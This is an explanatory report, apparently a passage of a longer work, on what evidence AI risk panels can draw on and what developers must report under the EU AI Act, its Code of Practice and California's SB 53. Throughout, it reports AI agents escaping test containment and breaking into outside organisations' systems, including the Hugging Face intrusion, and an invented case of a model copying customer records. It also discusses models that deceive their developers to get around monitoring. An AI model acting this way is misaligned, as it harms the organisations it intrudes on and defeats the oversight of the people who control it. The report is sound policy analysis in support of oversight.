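# Incident reports and whistleblowers as evidence for AI risk panels

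## What an AI risk panel does and where its evidence comes from

An AI risk panel is a group of outside experts appointed by a government or an international body to assess the dangers of artificial intelligence and advise or warn officials about them. The European Union has a scientific panel, established by law, of 60 experts who advise the AI Office. This office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers, the companies that train and offer these models ("providers" in the Act), hold most of the facts a panel needs: what a model can do, how it behaved in testing, what went wrong and how often.

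Governments want panels partly because they have to decide early, and a panel can offer an informed judgement before there is proof. The United Nations' expert panel on AI addressed this problem in its first report, in July 2026. According to the summary in beSpacific's *UN – Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*, officials cannot govern AI well without scientific evidence, but the chance to act may have passed before that evidence settles.

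The other reason is that governments are short of skilled staff. Agence Europe reported, before the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That is a small staff for an office that has to follow every leading AI developer in the world, and outside experts add to its capacity.

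### The EU scientific panel

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets its working rules. The Commission took applications between June and September 2025, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) recounts, and announced the members on 1 June 2026. The panel can have at most 60 members. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew, and sit as individuals, not as representatives of an employer or a country. Each EU state, as well as Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, has at least one national on the panel if a suitable candidate applies, and no more than three. Nationals of these countries must together fill at least four-fifths of the panel.

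Most members work in universities, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. The rest come from organisations linked to the public sector, independent research and civil society. Their fields include testing what models can do, offensive cyber capability, developers' own security and measuring computing power. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) explains that industry is represented instead on an Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed at the same time.

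During their term, panel members may not work for a developer or hold a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the panel's secretariat publishes their declarations of interest. This leaves some room for judgement. Before the appointments, a commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that the best people in the field often have ties to industry, through research grants, policy work or contracts to probe models for weaknesses, and that this is acceptable as long as a decent number of members have no such ties and the group as a whole is impartial. That seems reasonable, but the regulation has no corresponding independence test for what the members read, so all 60 experts could be wholly independent and still form their view from documents that one company wrote.

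The panel's main job is to help the AI Office apply the rules on general-purpose models. It advises on which models count as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models, whose developers have extra duties. It also helps to develop tests and benchmarks. National authorities can ask for its support, and the Commission can appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf. For each task, the Commission may name a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors, and it pays them if the AI Office requested the task. Members can also take up work on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no fee for that. Since most members have university jobs, this probably favours the AI Office's priorities over their own.

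Every member signs a declaration of confidentiality. Members may not reveal confidential information acquired through the panel, and the Commission can dismiss those who do. Developers would be unlikely to share trade secrets without these rules. But the rules also mean that a member who finds something alarming in a developer's file cannot take it to a newspaper, or even to another expert body. The panel's formal way to raise such a concern is the qualified alert.

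### What a qualified alert is for

A qualified alert is a reasoned warning from the panel to the AI Office about a general-purpose AI model. Under Article 90 of the Act, as set out on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the panel may issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The second ground is useful for powerful models that are not yet subject to the category's extra duties.

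"Suspect" is a low bar because the panel does not have to show that harm has happened or will happen. A credible tip or a single incident report could in principle be enough to start work on an alert. But the suspicion must be specific, and general unease about where AI is heading is not enough. An alert must identify the developer, state the relevant facts, give reasons and have the support of a majority of the members.

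An alert gets the panel a decision, normally within two weeks, on whether to use the Commission's powers over the model, though the AI Office can close the alert without acting on it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. An alert can also lead the Commission to place a model in the systemic-risk category, which requires its developer to assess and reduce risks, protect the model against attack and report serious incidents.

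The AI Office can act without an alert. In August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission used its new powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. So an alert matters most when the office has missed something, or has seen it and not acted.

### Meetings so far

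By the end of November 2026 the panel had held two regular meetings and one special one. The special meeting took place on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. It covered loss-of-control incidents, the monitorability of models (how well people or other software can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The meeting followed incidents that summer in which models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations.

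By mid-October the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office acted after it judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches in such cases.

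The panel has contributed to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic since 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked the companies about all instances in which models had breached containment (got out of the closed environment meant to hold them), whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. A company that writes up an incident chooses which one to report, but a request for all instances removes that choice if the company answers fully. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a press report of what appear to be the same questions, plus one about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Monitorability had been on the panel's agenda in October.

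The panel's members met in person for the first time at their second regular meeting, on 23 November. The AI Office briefed them on its enforcement, and they spent the afternoon discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Five days earlier, the chair had introduced the panel to the AI Board, where the member states sit, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

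The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions none, and neither does its account of the 23 November meeting. This is only weak evidence, because the panel could have sent an alert without the public knowing. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for trade secrets and other confidential business information, but its list of things to publish does not include alerts.

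### Bodies without the same access

Other expert bodies have a wider audience but no legal route to company information. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the first global AI safety summit in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it (Milmo, 2025, *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*). The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a mandate to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. In September 2026 it published a brief on the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people can keep AI agents under control. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes its tasks as annual reports and thematic briefs, and does not mention a power to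 demand a company's records. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and is also a member of the EU's. EU confidentiality rules would prevent him from sharing a developer's secrets with the UN panel, so he may have to leave out relevant information he learned in his EU role when he writes for the UN.

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). This gives a state agency legal access to incident information, but California has no standing panel of outside experts to receive it.

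### What a panel normally reads, and where the developer selects

Most of what a panel can read about a particular model comes from its developer. A system card, published with a new model, describes the model's abilities, the tests it went through and the safeguards around it. A safety framework is a standing policy in which the developer names the dangerous capabilities it watches for and the precautions it will take if a model reaches them. Evaluations are tests of a model's abilities and behaviour, which the developer runs itself or allows others to run. Since the summer of 2026, panels have also had developers' own write-ups of incidents to read.

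These documents can be honest and detailed and still mislead, because the developer decides what goes into them. For a system card, it chooses which tests to run, which version of the model to test, how hard to push the model to show what it can do, and which results to publish. If a developer runs forty tests for dangerous abilities and publishes thirty, every published figure may be correct, but the reader cannot tell whether the other ten tests found nothing notable, failed to work or gave alarming results. The developer also chooses when to publish. A card usually comes out with a release, so a model still in testing may not have one, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation at OpenAI at the time.

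With a safety framework, the developer shapes the evidence at an even earlier stage, because it decides what counts as dangerous and usually also judges whether a model has reached that threshold. A panel that checks a company against its own framework is therefore applying standards the company chose.

Outside testing helps, within the limits the developer allows. The developer has to let the testers in, decide which version they see and for how long, and agree on what they may publish. Eastmoney's *百余名专家联名呼吁：AI巨头应强化独立安全评估机制* (2026) reported that in September 2026 more than 100 AI experts and evaluators, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, warned in an open letter that outside evaluators cannot test effectively or credibly without enough resources, access and institutional protection. Public bodies have also had to rely on invitations. When Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm over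 its hacking ability, the EU's cybersecurity agency could expect to examine it because Anthropic had offered access. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen responded at the time that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory from August 2026.

Critics think the law relies too heavily on companies' own claims. In November 2026, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, told EU leaders in a letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' self-declarations. Uuk reports that they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and evaluation results.

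Developers' publications are still useful evidence. Nobody knows the models better, and a false statement to regulators or investors can be expensive. Developers also publish information that damages them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) recounts how Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all announced that their models had got into other organisations' systems. An admission like that is strong evidence that the event took place, but much weaker evidence about its cause, and almost no evidence of how many similar events the company left out.

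### Four questions that define independent evidence

A panel therefore needs a way to judge how much a piece of evidence depends on the company it concerns. It can do this largely by asking who noticed the event, who decided to disclose it, who wrote the account, and who can check it. From here on, "independent" evidence means evidence for which the answers do not all lead back to the developer. The table applies these questions to four common kinds of evidence.

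| Evidence | Who noticed? | Who decided to tell? | Who wrote the account? | Who can check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer, or testers it let in | The developer | The developer | Outsiders in part, by testing the released model; the full records stay with the developer |
| Required incident report | Often the developer, sometimes a victim or other outsider | Lawmakers, though the developer judges whether the event qualifies | The developer | The authority that receives it, if it can demand the records |
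| Employee's tip | Someone inside the company | The employee | The employee | An authority that can demand documents or interview staff |
| Victim's server logs | The victim | The victim | Software on the victim's machines, as events happened | Anyone to whom the victim gives the logs |

The definition is deliberately easy to meet. Even a system card can just meet it once the model is public and outsiders can repeat some of the tests. It is therefore more useful to ask how independent a piece of evidence is, and on which point. A required incident report leaves the developer less free to keep quiet, but the developer still describes what happened. According to Soares, Google said of its own incident that a Gemini model guessed credentials it believed to be within the scope of the test. That statement about the model's belief is an interpretation by the company that built the model.

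When an employee sends a tip, the company doesn't control whether the information gets out or how it is worded. But the employee may have seen only part of a project, misunderstood it, or have a grievance, and an anonymous sender is hard to question further. The tip's usefulness therefore depends heavily on whether the body receiving it can investigate. Fortune reported that the European Commission has opened a whistleblower tool and reserves the right to interview companies' staff during investigations, so it has a way to follow up on tips in the EU. A body without such powers may be unable to confirm a tip even if it is true.

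Server logs, the automatic records of who connected to a machine and what they did there, do best on all four questions. The software writes them before anyone has a reason to distort the account. But a victim can withhold them, out of embarrassment or because it does business with the developer, and a skilled intruder can sometimes alter them. Logs also cover only the victim's machines, so they can show that something used a stolen password at a certain minute, but not what instructions the model had, whether its overseers noticed, or whether it had tried the same thing elsewhere the week before. For that, the panel must again rely on the developer's records, though it can now compare them with the logs.

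The fourth question deserves the most weight, because a good check can make up for bad answers to the other three. If the AI Office can compare a system card with the raw test results, the card becomes better evidence than a dramatic tip that nobody can follow up. The first three questions help a panel avoid a more common mistake, counting the same evidence twice. Ten news stories about a company's blog post, for example, should count as one account from the company itself.

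## What developers must report under the EU AI Act

A developer can decide what to put in a system card, but EU law requires it to report certain incidents. Few governments had imposed such a duty when the EU's began. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted only China and the EU as having adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The EU's duty is a single clause in the AI Act. It depends on a definition elsewhere in the Act, and most of the practical detail comes from a voluntary code.

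### The definition and the duty

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights
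- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

An event counts as a serious incident only if harm has actually happened. If a model finds a way out of its test environment and an engineer stops it before it causes harm, the event doesn't qualify. The scientific panel needs only a reasoned suspicion to issue a qualified alert, so it can warn much earlier than developers have to report. A panel that waits for incident reports will often be too late to warn about the dangers they describe, though it may still be able to warn about later ones.

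Article 55(1)(c) requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document ..." relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. According to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, they must report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The clause sets no deadline in days and does not explain which information is relevant.

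This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the Act but not the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

### Deadlines and follow-up reports

The *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for the reports that Article 55 requires "without undue delay". Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, who can sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. A developer that has not signed must still report, but it has no fixed deadline and can dispute with the AI Office whether a delay was undue.

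The deadline for the first report depends on the harm. The table compares the Code's deadlines with those in Article 73 of the Act, which sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems.

| What happened | Code of Practice: first report to the AI Office | Article 73: report to a national authority |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
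| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread across several EU countries |

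Under the Code, the period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Signatories also commit to report when they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the harm, so they don't need proof of causation. The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances.

The row on cybersecurity breaches has no counterpart in Article 3(49)'s list of harms. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading of the Code. A developer could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the harms listed in the Act. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that these guidelines are not binding.

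The first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and the available material on the model's role. It must also describe the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The root cause analysis, which covers the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed, can follow later, so a panel member who sees only the first report may not learn why the incident happened.

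While an incident remains unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolution. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The developer's decisions therefore determine when the 60 days begin, and a full explanation could take many months without breaching any deadline.

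A developer may include several similar incidents in its report on the first one, so a panel that counts reports may undercount incidents. The developer must keep the information it gathers for at least five years, so the AI Office can ask for it if doubts arise later.

### The Commission's template

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving models with systemic risk. Its fields follow the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

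Among other gaps, the template has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that one would expect it. The European Commission's template for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has this field and another for the date the company became aware that it had something to report.

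The Code requires a report to state when the incident started and ended, but not the day the developer learned that its model was involved, although the deadlines run from that day. The AI Office may therefore be unable to tell from a report whether it arrived on time. It could fix this by adding a line for that date to the form, and until then it would have to ask the developer.

The Commission also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Code contains a similar statement. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that this matters most for ambiguous events, because a developer that fears looking guilty has a reason to decide that an event falls below the threshold. His example is OpenAI's report about agents that had taken over a German wiki, an event that he thinks did not obviously meet the legal definition.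 The Commission can still investigate what a report reveals, however, and act legal leaves open whether the no-admission principle will hold in practice.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or forms part of a medical device. The company that offers such a system must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on the market, in the country where they occurred. The definition of a serious incident is the same.

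One event can fall under both duties. Suppose a hospital uses a triage system built on a general-purpose model, and a patient dies after the system wrongly ranks the case as minor. The company that sold the system would report to the national authority, and the model's developer, if it found out, would report to the AI Office. The two companies would have different records and different reasons to shift blame, so each account would be a useful check on the other.

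Article 73 is also better at preserving evidence. The company must investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Code's commitment on incident reporting has no similar rule, so a developer could retrain or patch a model within hours of an incident, perhaps for good safety reasons. The AI Office would then be examining a different model from the one that caused the problem.

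For now, panels should not expect reports under Article 73. When the Commission opened its consultation on the duty in September 2025, it expected the rules to apply from August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2026 amendments moved the start date for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Article 73 duty most likely starts on the same dates, since it applies only to high-risk systems. But Steptoe notes that the amendments do not change the start dates of duties they do not specifically address, so this is not certain. The place to check is the amended Article 113, which sets the dates.

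The guidance on Article 73 does not appear to be final either. The European Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). It still listed the guidance as under preparation when it proposed the amendments, and it has less reason to hurry now that the high-risk rules are postponed.

*Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* is the European Commission's most detailed account of what the shared definition means. But the draft expressly excludes the duty on general-purpose models, so developers of those models can treat its tests as suggestions at most.

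### A definition written for systems, applied to models

Article 3(49) covers incidents of an AI *system*, while Article 55 places duties on the developers of *models*. A model is the trained component of a system, which is the working product built around it, with an interface, tools and instructions.

Under a very strict reading of the definition, a model on its own could never have a serious incident, and Article 55(1)(c) would have little effect. A more sensible reading is that the duty covers incidents in any system that runs on the model. Most incidents that worry panels fit this reading. For example, an agent that breaks into a server needs tools and a network connection, and with those it meets the Act's broad definition of an AI system.

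The mismatch between the Act and the Code matters more when no system malfunctions. If a thief copies a model's weights from a developer's storage, the consequences could be grave, though the model may not have been running. The Code requires a signatory to report the theft within five days. Under the Act alone, the developer could argue that the theft was not an incident "of an AI system" and has caused no listed harm so far.

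When another company builds a product on a developer's model, the developer may never see what went wrong in that product. The Code therefore requires signatories to make it easier for such companies, users and others to report incidents, either to the developer or directly to the authorities. Signatories must also look at police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Developers decide how thoroughly to search these sources, and those that search properly will find more incidents.

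### What counts as a cause

The words "directly or indirectly" make the definition much broader. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the Commission proposes a familiar legal test, under which an incident is a cause if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it. An incident can meet this test even if another person acts between it and the harm. The Commission's examples include a system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, and a credit score that leads a bank to refuse a loan.

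These examples are simple because each system has one job. A general-purpose model may be several steps away from the harm, with a criminal's decisions in between. Suppose someone uses a model to improve malicious software, a second person buys the software, and it shuts down a clinic's records. The attack might have happened anyway with a different model, but perhaps a week later or less effectively. Under the Commission's test, the harm "in its concrete form" would then have been different, which points towards causation. However, the draft limits indirect causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The developer could dispute whether this misuse was reasonably foreseeable.

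Most of the evidence for this is in the developer's own logs. The clinic knows that its records went down, and the police may have the malicious software, but normally only the developer can see which prompts produced which code. If the developer does not investigate, it may never suspect a link "with reasonable likelihood", even though that is a low standard of proof.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague, and that businesses have criticised the confusion this causes when they try to set up reporting procedures. This is a fair complaint from companies that want to comply, but those that would rather not report can use the vagueness as an excuse.

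### Whether the duty covers a model still in testing

The dispute over models in testing matters more to a panel than the other two, because developers often test their most capable models for months before release, and some are never released.

The argument that the Act doesn't cover models before they are placed on the EU market rests on its definitions. A "provider" is someone who develops a model and places it on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model has a similar exclusion. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* therefore concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reads the definitions together, reaches much the same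 view, and calls the result a structural gap. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* also treats the Article 55 duties as starting when a model is placed on the market.

The Commission disagrees and, as Soares reported, told Tech Policy Press that a developer's duties for an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of a model's training. The Code similarly commits signatories to report serious incidents across a model's whole life. The Commission has already applied this view to OpenAI, which it considers to have missed a required report about models that got out of a test in May 2026, according to Soares.

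Article 55(1)(b) of the Act lends support to the Commission's position. It requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use, which would be odd if development lay wholly outside the Act. The other side can answer that the clause applies only to models that reach the market, and covers how they were developed only in retrospect. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house.

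The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that reaches a stranger's server is in the real world, but the Act describes the plan for a real-world test as a document covering matters such as the test's objectives, duration and monitoring. This suggests that legislators had deliberate trials in mind. A developer whose agent escaped a sealed test could therefore argue that it never ran a real-world test. A court might accept that reading, though it would be strange for a developer to avoid the duties attached to real-world testing because it caused the test by accident.

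Whether a developer must report an incident may depend on which model was involved. In the Code, "model" includes all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, among them the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. If a company strips the safeguards from a model it already sells and tests that version, the case for a duty to report is fairly strong. The case is weakest for a wholly new research model that the company never intends to release. The Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to cover such a model, and the EU's courts could reject the position of the Commission, which enforces the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori sees the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when something enters the market.

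Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, bring the dispute to bear on the Hugging Face break-in. They conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. Under the Act, a duty to report an incident of this kind depends on four premises:

1. *The company is a provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk.* This is easy for OpenAI, which sells such models in the EU. It would be harder for a laboratory that had not yet released anything there.
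2. *The duty reaches the model that took part.* Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report, according to which an internal research model "had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". The word "broadest" implies that other models were involved. If one of them was already on the market, the duty could attach through that model, whatever the status of the research model. In a future incident, an unreleased model might act alone.
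3. *The event led to a listed harm.* A break-in is not enough by itself under Article 3(49). Someone has to show, for example, that it breached duties protecting fundamental rights or seriously harmed property.
4. *The AI system's behaviour directly or indirectly caused that harm.* This is usually the easiest step when an agent breaks in by itself, and becomes harder when people act in between.

An incident has to pass all four, so an equally alarming one could escape the duty because of a detail that has little to do with danger, such as whether a released model was running alongside the research model. The third premise can also be challenged in the Hugging Face case. Fischer and Presta link to Bastians and Herbosch's article when they write that the definition arguably would not cover the attack, since it caused no death or injury, infrastructure disruption, rights infringement or serious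 harm to property. But the article's summary describes the incident as reportable. A panel member who comes across the argument second-hand should check which version they have.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer believes it is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills in a sealed environment, but someone has misconfigured the network. The model gets into a Dutch parcel company's server, treats it as part of the test, and copies 40,000 customer records and some software code. The server keeps running and nobody is hurt. On 3 March an automatic alert flags odd traffic, and on 20 March the developer's engineers confirm what happened.

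The developer's lawyers first note that the model is not on the market, so on the narrow reading the Act doesn't apply and the analysis ends there. The developer will probably continue the analysis if it has signed the Code or wants to stay on good terms with the Commission. The company makes this decision alone, and people outside may not know about it.

There is less room to argue about whether this was an incident of an AI system. The model was running with tools and a network connection, and the Commission's draft guidance lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction. The test was not supposed to reach a real company, so the developer would have a weak defence in saying that the model did exactly what the test asked, only in the wrong place.

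The developer has most freedom in deciding whether the incident caused a listed harm. Nobody died or fell ill. A parcel company might count as critical infrastructure, but its service continued. The draft guidance treats damage to property as serious when the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, but copying leaves the original data usable. The remaining category is fundamental rights, which in EU law include the protection of personal data such as the customer records. The draft guidance would make only significant, large-scale interference with these rights reportable, so the developer must decide whether 40,000 names and addresses are enough. If it deletes the files without examining them, it may sincerely report that it has no evidence of personal data in them. If the model had copied only the software code, there might be no listed harm.

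Causation is simple here because the copying would not have happened without the model. It would be less simple if the model had left a password exposed and a criminal had used it in April.

Finally, the developer has to decide which deadline applies and which date to count from. It would have five days to report the event as a serious cybersecurity breach, or fifteen to report it as a breach of fundamental rights. If it became aware of the event on 3 March and the five-day deadline applies, the report is due by 8 March. If it became aware on 20 March and chooses the fifteen-day category, the report is due by 4 April. The developer could offer a reasonable explanation for either date, though they are almost four weeks apart.

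Many developers would report the incident out of caution. But one that did not could defend its decision at several steps, and the AI Office would see neither the incident nor the developer's reasoning. The authorities might still learn of the incident from the parcel company. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires companies in certain sectors to report incidents that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption to their services. But the parcel company has to notice the intrusion first, and it may not realise that the intruder was an AI model.

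### The argument for a high threshold

There are good reasons not to make developers report everything. Models often behave unexpectedly, especially in tests designed to provoke them, and a duty to report every surprise would flood the AI Office with trivial reports. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems describes the focus on serious incidents as a filter that keeps authorities from receiving information that needs no action or attention. A small office busy sorting false alarms could easily miss a serious incident. Developers might also record fewer problems internally if every record could create a legal duty.

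The overload argument is stronger for high-risk systems than for the most capable models. Banks, employers and hospitals across Europe may use thousands of high-risk systems. Far fewer companies build advanced general-purpose models, and the Commission's first requests for information in August 2026 went to just over 30 developers. Even if each reported an incident every month, the AI Office would receive fewer than 400 reports a year. That is a lot for a small team, but the team could read the short reports quickly and follow up on the few that matter.

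A high threshold also undermines early warning, which the Commission's draft lists as the first aim of the Article 73 duty. A definition that requires actual harm delays the warning until the harm has happened. This is a particular problem for risks such as loss of control, where the worst outcomes may be rare and irreversible and the useful evidence comes from smaller failures beforehand.

The Code partly addresses this in its rules on near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Hennis points out that the Act does not mention near misses, but three of the Code's measures do, those on identifying risks, reassessing the safety framework and updating the report on a model. The Code's commitment on incident reporting also calls for near-miss data in a serious incident report if the developer detects a pattern connected to that incident.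 Signatories therefore have to pay attention to near misses, but without a serious incident they have no separate duty to report one as it happens.

A better threshold could depend on what the model did rather than on whether anyone was harmed. Developers could report promptly whenever a model leaves its test environment or enters an outside system without permission, and briefly summarize other near misses every few months. Both triggers are easier to check than "serious harm", and neither requires developers to report every odd answer or failed test. Developers would still report some trivial cases, such as an agent loading a public web page it was meant to avoid, but reading about harmless escapes is much better than not hearing about escapes until one does damage.

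## What developers must report in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. The law clearly covers models that are still in testing, which the EU's AI Act may not. But the harm must be more serious than under the EU's Act before a company has to report it, and the best-known AI incident of 2026 was not serious enough to qualify.

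### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This total includes later fine-tuning as well as the first training run. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that computing power, so some models in the EU's category fall outside California's law.

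A company becomes a frontier developer when training starts, so it cannot argue that a model is exempt until it goes on sale. The reporting form must also include whether an incident was associated with internal use.

A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. A well-funded start-up with no product could therefore have a duty to report but face no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of their yearly revenue and far below the EU's maximum fine. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty.

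### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The definition of a critical safety incident depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

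| Incident | Condition attached |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation | It results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | It results in harm |
| A developer or user loses control of a frontier model | It causes death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

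If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it until someone was hurt as a result. By then it might be impossible to trace the injury to the theft. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to report the theft itself. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition than its reporting rule, and also cover theft that results in property damage.

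Deception is the only part of the definition that can be reportable before anyone suffers harm, so it is the most likely to give an early warning. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to decide whether a model was deceptive and how much the risk of catastrophe grew.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold

*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which lasted roughly two and a half days, and accessed five customer datasets. The state said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's wording makes it easy to see why for three of the four kinds of incident it covers.

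The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face, and may have been able to reach a frontier model's weights. Even if they could, the result would be the same, because no injuries from the intrusion have been reported.

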